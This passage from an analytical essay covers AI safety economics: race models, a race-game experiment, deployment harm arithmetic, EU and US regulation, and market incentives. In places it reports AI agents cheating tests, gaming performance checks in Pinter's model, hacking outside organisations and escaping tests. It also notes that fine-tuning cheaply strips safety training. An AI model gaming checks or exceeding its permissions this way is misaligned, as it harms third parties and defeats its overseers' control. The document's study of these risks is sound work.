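safety: s = A · X_s^α / p^θ.

A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, while α and β measure how quickly the results grow with computing. Safety, s, is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance that it does not. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner receives a prize worth 1, but if anyone causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses d.

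The number θ represents the safety tax. When θ is large, each gain in performance makes safety much harder to achieve. The tax can be negative if customers reject unsafe products, as they might with self-driving cars.

Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if θ is smaller. This is because doubling spending on both safety and performance multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1, so the doubling raises the odds of safety by 19% when θ is 0.5 and lowers them by 16% when θ is 1.5. In the second case, the added performance makes safety harder to achieve, and the extra safety work doesn't fully make up for it.

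Unlike cheaper computing, cheaper alignment makes safety work more productive without directly improving performance. In this model that means a higher A. Jensen and colleagues don't report what happens when A rises for everyone, but it follows from their equations. Suppose there are two identical developers, α and β are both 0.5, and each developer's loss from a disaster equals the value of the prize. Each starts with a 90% chance of not causing a disaster, and then A doubles.

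| Chance that neither developer causes a disaster | Small safety tax (θ = 0.5) | Large safety tax (θ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 81% | 81% |
| After, if spending doesn't change | 90% | 90% |
| After, once both developers adjust | 87% | 83% |

With the small tax, both developers cut their safety computing by about 30% and spend 24% more on performance, but keep most of the gain. With the large tax, they roughly double their spending on performance and give up nearly all of the gain. Risk still falls slightly in both cases.

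Nobody has measured θ for real models. Jensen and colleagues cite early evidence from Anthropic that training for helpfulness and harmlessness scales similarly with model size, which suggests that α and β may be close. The safety tax probably differs between kinds of alignment. It was negative for InstructGPT but is likely higher for honest conduct in long tasks, which is costly to test and monitor.

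The effect also depends on who gets the cheaper resource. Jensen and colleagues find that if one developer receives a large enough subsidy, the chance of disaster falls towards zero, because its rivals can't compete and it can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that winning is worth a fixed amount, however capable the winner's system is. Smaller subsidies can increase the risk of disaster. When the safety tax is high, helping a weaker developer catch up puts more pressure on both to cut corners. Even helping a developer that is somewhat more careful than its rivals often reduces safety, because the rivals respond by taking more risk.

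Open recipes and hosted training are available to everyone, but probably help followers more than leaders, who already have good methods of their own. They may therefore narrow the gap, and in this model a narrower gap is dangerous when the safety tax is high. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model at many chosen settings, but did not prove them in general. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of related work, warns against relying too heavily on any one of these models, including its own.

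### When speed is the main danger

In the models described so far, risk depends on how capable a system is and how much safety work goes into it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds the pace of development, which matters because safety knowledge takes time to build up. In its model, laboratories divide their computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Each laboratory gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

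Gan's main scenario assumes three racing laboratories and a 75% chance of catastrophe during 18 months of very rapid progress. These figures are illustrative, taken from another group's scenario, and are not estimates. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6% if every laboratory raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%. It would fall much further, to 4.1%, if they agreed on a slower pace that served their joint interest, but the same progress would then take 69 months.

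In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Real releases fall well short of this because they are delayed, laboratories keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals can read what the others publish.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can pause, race or develop at any speed in between. They risk disaster only when the more advanced company's capability exceeds a safety threshold. When the companies are equally capable, both pause if they are not too far above the threshold and race if they are well above it. Safety research that raised the threshold could therefore lead companies to pause when they would otherwise have raced.

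### An experiment with competing players

Most of this work is theoretical, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on 338 people recruited online who played a simple race game in pairs. Each player acted as a company developing a technology and chose in every round between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

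The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds therefore faced a 30% risk.

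Neither preregistered hypothesis held up. Participants were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The first result is also weak evidence against risk compensation. If people behave the same way when the maximum risk drops from 90% to 60%, they suffer fewer setbacks. The difference from the 10% group was larger, so a big enough drop may still change behaviour, but that difference was not statistically significant from the second round onwards once the analysis accounted for how the race had gone.

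The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people copied their opponents. For a participant who was level in the race and had just chosen safely, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Position in the race also mattered, though the evidence for this finding, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result barely reached statistical significance, and only in the analysis that included first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen unsafe development while their opponent had not, being ahead did not appear to reduce the odds of another unsafe choice.

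These associations emerged after the planned tests had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them. The participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer can harm other people. If the copying is real, one careless release could make the next more likely, and cheaper alignment would do little to stop this unless it also reduced the advantage of moving first.

### New developers and new deployments

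Cheaper alignment also brings in developers who would not otherwise have released anything, but the economic models mostly leave this out. Jensen and colleagues fix the number of competitors and suggest studying entry and exit in later work. Gan varies the number of laboratories and finds that, in the cases calculated, total risk rises as more join, even when each one slows down. That result concerns frontier laboratories, not the small companies that adapt their AI models.

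*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) concludes that possible entrants and open-weight models give companies more alternatives when bargaining with an AI provider but don't change how much anyone invests in safety. That conclusion assumes that an open-weight model behaves like the provider's own model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) includes the cost of entering the market, but it uses that cost to study prices and openness and has no measure of safety.

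Simple arithmetic shows why entry matters. Suppose developers would have shipped A deployments anyway, and cheaper alignment lowers the harm from each one from h0 to h1. Another B deployments are new. A share d of these replaces use of a safer model, whose harm was h2. The total change in harm is

−A(h0 − h1) + B·h1 − dB·h2.

Suppose there are 100 existing deployments (A), and safety improvements cut the harm from each one from 10 arbitrary units (h0) to 4 (h1). This prevents 600 units of harm. Each new deployment adds 4 units but replaces an average of 0.5 safer deployments (d), which would each have caused 1 unit (h2), for a net increase of 3.5. Total harm therefore rises once there are more than about 171 new deployments, even though each existing one is safer.

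The number changes a great deal with the quality of the cheap alignment.

| Harm per deployment after alignment (h1) | New deployments at which total harm starts to rise |
|---|---|
| 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 171 |
| 2 | 533 |
| 1 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | never |

If alignment is mostly cosmetic and lowers harm only from 10 to 9, a dozen new deployments cancel the benefit. If it lowers harm from 10 to 0.5, a new deployment does no more harm on average than the use it replaces.

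The effect on risk also depends on what people were using before. If half of the new deployments replaced crude models with a harm of 10 instead of safer ones with a harm of 1, each new deployment would reduce total harm by one unit on average, and growth in deployments would improve safety. For example, a company that replaces an old, badly trained chatbot lowers total harm, while one that moves its customer service from a well-guarded closed model to an unfiltered open one raises it.

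This calculation is only illustrative and leaves out all benefits. A Tamil assistant or a hospital's record-keeping tool may be worth having even if it adds to total harm. The formula also counts all deployments equally, so the number of derivatives on Hugging Face, most of which are little used, would be a very poor estimate of B.

B should also count only deployments that exist because alignment became cheaper. Many companies download a finished assistant and do no preference training of their own. They may have entered the market because the weights were free, but the assistant might have been less attractive, or not existed at all, if its developer had needed to buy millions of human judgements.

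Nobody has measured h1 and h2 either. In Gray Swan's test, the open-weight models cheated 4 to 11 times as often as Claude Fable 5.2, so a ratio of 4 to 1 is not extreme, but cheating in a test is a rough stand-in for harm. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that companies that adapt a model can also make it more capable, often at fairly low cost. That could raise h1.

### Better alignment and misuse

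Harm can increase even if every developer is careful, because a model that does what its user wants is also more useful to a user with bad intentions. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that such a system, if misaligned, might try to take power from humanity, since power would help it achieve almost any goal. Aligning it would reduce that danger, but the people in control of an aligned system could use it to dominate everyone else. They could not do this with a system that didn't reliably follow their wishes, so this kind of misuse depends on successful alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques, and likely improvements to them,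 plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They suggest that the same tradeoff may exist in a milder form for today's AI.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and better alignment raises the share of requests a model carries out as the user intends from 60% to 90%. Out of a million requests, failures for honest users fall by about 300,000, while successful malicious requests rise from 600 to 900. The change is harmful overall if a successful malicious request does more than about 1,000 times as much damage as an ordinary failure. Unlike a rude poem, a serious cyberattack could plausibly do that much damage.

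Alignment can also include training a model to refuse some requests. If the same training made the model refuse 80% of the malicious requests, only 180 would succeed, fewer than before. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that, in principle, alignment need not increase misuse, and designers often want a model to refuse some users. They also recommend making models harder to manipulate, using controls that don't depend on the model's goals, and improving governance.

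This reply works best when the designer keeps control of the model. If someone strips the refusals from a downloaded copy, successful malicious requests go back up to 900. Preference training is equally cheap whether it teaches a model to refuse or to comply. A developer that releases weights therefore can't count on refusals to offset the extra usefulness of a better-aligned model.

However, poor alignment is weak protection against many kinds of misuse. A scammer who wants a convincing email can ask several times and keep the best attempt, so a somewhat more reliable model makes little difference. Reliability matters more to someone who wants an agent to work through dozens of steps unsupervised. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 50 steps without an error about 8% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so about 61% of the time. The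 misuse argument therefore applies more strongly to training that makes agents reliable than to training that makes a chatbot polite.

### Whether safety research can increase total risk

Apart from misuse, safety research might also do more harm than good by leading a developer to release a system it would otherwise have withheld. Suppose a developer accepts up to a 5% chance of disaster and estimates the risk of a new system at 8%. It doesn't release the system, so the public faces no risk from it. If safety research then cuts the risk to 4%, the developer releases the system and the public faces that 4% risk. A limit below 4% would have prevented this, but a developer that bears only part of the harm has reason to accept more risk than the public would.

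The argument assumes that nobody else would release a similar system. If a less careful competitor were going to release one with an 8% risk anyway, giving that competitor the same research would halve the risk. Such competitors exist in much of the near-frontier market, where several companies release comparable models within months of one another. They are less likely to exist for a system that only one or two laboratories could build.

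Expensive safety work can also put careful developers at a disadvantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. If those competitors gain a lead, they attract more investment and set the pace of development for everyone. Cheaper alignment and testing would reduce this disadvantage, which is a reason to lower the cost even if total spending on safety doesn't rise.

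Some safety research also makes developers more cautious. The reader who questioned Trammell's model argued that a lot of technical work helps people agree on how dangerous AI is. Without that agreement, the developer that most underestimates the risk is the most likely to press ahead. A test that reveals deception can stop a release, but a technique that only makes a model seem safer makes a release more likely.

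A race can undermine this benefit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that much safety research consists of evaluating risks, and that these evaluations lose much of their value if a developer will not slow down in response to the results. Racing also leaves less time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives.

Trammell suggests favouring work that improves the safety of systems developers would release anyway more than that of the more dangerous systems they are holding back. Safety examples for near-frontier assistants, and classifiers for the companies that host them, largely fit this description. Preference training and automated graders are harder to confine to these assistants, because the leading laboratories also use them on their most capable models.

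## Rules, buyers and platforms that reward or neglect careful alignment

A developer that bears only part of the harm its model causes has too little reason to test the model carefully, even when testing is cheap. Laws, customers, hosting companies and insurers could all give it more reason. So far, laws mainly affect the largest developers, and customers put pressure on developers mainly over faults they can see.

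### Who answers for a modified model

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, broadly whoever develops a model and offers it on the European market under its own name, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges. The Act does not say when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one, but *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) does.

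A modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm across the EU). The Commission's practical test is whether the modifier's own training used more than a third as many computing operations as the original model's training. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

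Ordinary fine-tuning falls well below these thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The larger of the two small-team budgets given earlier included training GLM-5.3 on about 4 billion tokens of demonstrations. Even if every parameter were active for every token, that would take

6 × 753 billion × 4 billion = 1.8 × 10²² operations,

which is about 1/180 of the threshold for a model with systemic risk.

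Cursor is an exception. It says it used about three times as much computing to train Composer 2 as went into the base model, which is nine times the threshold. Under the Commission's test, that made Cursor the provider of Composer 2 in Europe. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold in 2025 but thought the number might grow.

The amount of compute used is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. Tse and colleagues point out that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. A team could do this for a few dollars and remain far below the threshold. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines leave room to judge each case separately, so the Commission could in principle treat such a team as a provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional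 circumstances. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### What open-weight developers are exempt from

All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Providers from outside the EU need a representative there.

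A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, without charging for it, is exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative. The Commission reasons that publishing the weights and information about the model's design and use already makes it transparent. But weights reveal little about how a developer chose its data or tested the result. A company that builds on a closed model has a right to some of this information, while one that builds on an exempt open-weight model has only what the developer chose to publish, which is often very little.

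The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it can also designate smaller models. Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attackers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

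### Which duties apply in December 2026

| Rules | Whom they cover | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Providers of models above about 10²³ operations | In force; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| EU, systemic risk | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated ones | In force, with the same extra time for older models |
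| EU, high-risk uses of AI | Providers and users of systems in sensitive areas | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same thresholds as California | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

A recent amendment delayed the high-risk rules, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The New York date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the California date comes from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

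The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

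By October the EU was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. One of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act had complained that the EU learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post.

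The two American laws, in California and New York, mainly require openness about safety. Large developers must publish their procedures for managing serious risks. New York first defined a large developer by its computing but later adopted California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

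Both states add the operations used in later fine-tuning to those used to train the original model, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. A small company that fine-tunes a model already above 10²⁶ operations might therefore count as a frontier developer, though it would not under the EU's test. Its low revenue would still exempt it from the heaviest duties.

| Developer | EU | California and New York |
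|---|---|---|
| Individual or small team adapting a downloaded model | Not a provider | Below the revenue threshold |
| Public institute such as the Allen Institute for AI | Basic duties at most, with the open-source exemption | Below the computing threshold |
| Z.ai or MiniMax | Systemic-risk duties for any model above 10²⁵ operations, even an open one | Far below the revenue threshold in 2025 |
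| Leading laboratory | All duties | All duties once it has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations |

The entry for the Allen Institute is based on a rough estimate that training Olmo 3 took around 2 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming the processors ran at about 40% of their top speed.

In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

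### A voluntary framework for open-weight models

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for open-weight models at or near the frontier. It has six stages, in which a developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds for unacceptable ones, analyses the model, decides whether to release it, reduces the remaining risks and assigns responsibility for the whole process.

Tse and colleagues adapted these stages from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For models of intermediate risk, that framework relied on checking customers' identities, filtering requests and replies, and monitoring use. All three require the developer to control access to the model. The new version replaces them with measures that work before release or remain in the weights, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. It also sets lower thresholds for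 dangerous capabilities, because nobody can withdraw the model if the developer has misjudged it.

Before release, developers should test how dangerous the model could become in the hands of someone with money and expertise by fine-tuning it for harmful uses, editing its weights and trying other ways to remove its safeguards. They should also give auditors full access and estimate how much danger the release would add by comparing the model with tools that people can already get. If they later change the training data, the post-training or the tools the model can use, they should repeat the affected tests.

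The result puts the model in one of three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green model in full, but only if modified versions would be acceptable too. They should release a yellow model gradually or with restrictions, and hold back a red one. Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a gradual release. Selected security partners tested it first. Z.ai then widened access and opened its hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

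Tse and colleagues acknowledge that when each model is compared with those already available, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Ten successive releases that each raised the risk by 5% would leave it 63% higher. They therefore recommend reviewing the thresholds periodically.

The framework requires much less for models well below the frontier, where it treats simplified tests and self-regulation as sufficient. It also omits loss of control from its list of risks, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. A developer could therefore follow the framework closely and still pay little attention to whether its model cheats or deceives in long tasks.

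The framework is voluntary and has no signatories, inspections or penalties. Z.ai also helped write it, and readers might use it to judge Z.ai's own models. It may still have some influence, since a customer or regulator can now ask a developer which of the framework's tests it ran. Some of its recommendations also overlap with the EU's binding duties for models with systemic risk.

### What buyers notice

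Customers could demand careful alignment themselves, but they can see very little of it in a normal product trial. Suppose a company tries a model on 500 requests. If the model needlessly refuses 2% of them, the company will see about ten refusals. If the model does something dangerous once in 10,000 requests, the company has only a 5% chance of seeing it happen during the trial. Even if a second model did so ten times as often, the company would see no incidents in 61% of such trials, so it would often see no difference between the two models.

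The two faults also affect the company differently. A needless refusal annoys its own staff or customers, whereas a cyberattack or a leaked password may harm a stranger instead. A developer that responds to its customers will therefore work hard to make its model helpful and reduce refusals, but it can neglect rare dangerous behavior for a long time without losing sales.

Buyers react to failures that become public, as Meta did when it suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach. To act earlier, buyers would have to make test results a condition of purchase. Banks and hospitals already question software suppliers about security, and could also ask how often an agent exceeds its permissions. In the EU, companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office if its provider gives them inadequate documentation, but this doesn't help if the model is open-weight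 and its developer is exempt from the documentation requirement.

### Hosts, liability and insurance

Platforms that distribute models can refuse the worst ones. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained on posts from an internet forum notorious for racist abuse. The block could not affect copies people had already made. Tse and colleagues see platforms as the natural place for checks on who downloads a model, now that developers no longer control access. But they note that restrictions in a model's licence often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's platform remains its provider, so the platform does not take on the provider's duties by hosting it.

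Courts can hold a company responsible for what its AI system tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This liability gives companies some reason to test the models they deploy, but the sum was only C$812. It is much less clear who is liable when a stranger modifies an open-weight model to do harm, and Tse and colleagues leave that question open.

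Liability also has less effect on small developers. Suppose careful testing cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million accident from 0.5% to 0.1%. The testing saves an average of $20,000 a year, more than the $13,000 set aside for it in the smaller budget given earlier. But a developer with only $200,000 to lose saves itself just $800 a year, because the victims bear the rest of the loss.

Compulsory insurance could reward careful developers by charging them lower premiums. The insurer would have to know how much a given set of tests reduces the risk, and there are few past accidents to learn from. If it can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it will charge both the same, and careful developers will get no reward for what they spent on testing.

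### Whether prices can restrain a misaligned agent

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, considers whether prices could limit the harm from misaligned AI even if nobody inspects it. In Pinter's model, each firm owns a fixed amount of AI capacity, and an AI agent divides it between useful work, a, and an unauthorised task, b, such as passing performance checks without solving the real problem. The owner knows what the agent wants but cannot control how it divides the capacity. The agent maximises

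m × (profit from a) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀).

Here ψ is the weight the agent places on its own score, and b₀ sets how quickly further diversion loses its appeal. Diversion can also cause a disaster that hits every firm, and m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for it. If X is the total diversion by all agents, the chance of the disaster is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX).

Falling wages discourage agents from diverting capacity. When agents divert more, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. The remaining useful work then becomes more profitable at the margin, so an agent that cares about profit has a reason to divert less. If ψ is small enough, the agent may divert nothing, despite its misaligned goal.

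The risk of disaster weakens this effect. A disaster destroys profit but not the agent's score, so the agent gains less from useful work as disaster becomes more likely. In one of Pinter's examples, with ξ = 5, this produces two stable outcomes. In the better one, agents divert about 3% of capacity, which makes the chance of disaster 14%. In the worse one, they divert 87% and disaster is almost certain. These numbers are illustrative. Pinter also asked leading language models for plausible values, and their central answers gave a single outcome with little diversion, but such answers are a weak basis for a forecast.

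The result depends on agents valuing their owners' profits and on a disaster reducing the score by a smaller proportion than it reduces profits. If both fell in the same proportion, the feedback would disappear. The discipline comes from wages rather than from customers choosing safer products, so the model is no evidence that buyers will reward careful developers.

In Pinter's analysis of verification, each firm is too small to affect the shared risk, so it ignores that risk when deciding how much AI to buy. If all firms spend more on checking their AI agents, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and cancels part of the benefit. Everyone can be better off if all firms move a little spending from AI capacity to verification, but no firm has enough reason to do so alone.

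### The cost of compliance

Critics of such rules often object that compliance costs would restore the advantage large companies lost when alignment became cheaper. Much of the cost is fixed, since a legal review or a safety report costs about the same however many customers a company has. If meeting the full set of systemic-risk duties cost $500,000 a year, that would be nearly three times the smaller team's whole budget, 19% of the larger team's, 2.5% of what Arcee spent on Trinity-Large, and about 0.001% of OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026.

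Supporters of the rules can reply that these thresholds spare small developers almost entirely. The Commission also limits the duties of most modifiers that do become providers to documenting their own changes and data. But sparing small developers gives up most of the safety benefit among them, because no rule on general-purpose models requires the teams with the least money for testing to test.

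A lighter duty would avoid part of this conflict. Lawmakers could require anyone who publishes or sells a modified model to run the same safety tests before and after the change. By the earlier estimates, each round of tests would cost less than $15 for refusals and about $6,000, or 3% of the smaller budget, to rule out a 0.1% rate of misconduct in long tasks. A public body could write one set of tests for everyone, but developers might then train their models to pass them. To keep the tests secret, a regulator would have to run them itself. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while people upload about 200 new versions of Qwen alone every day.
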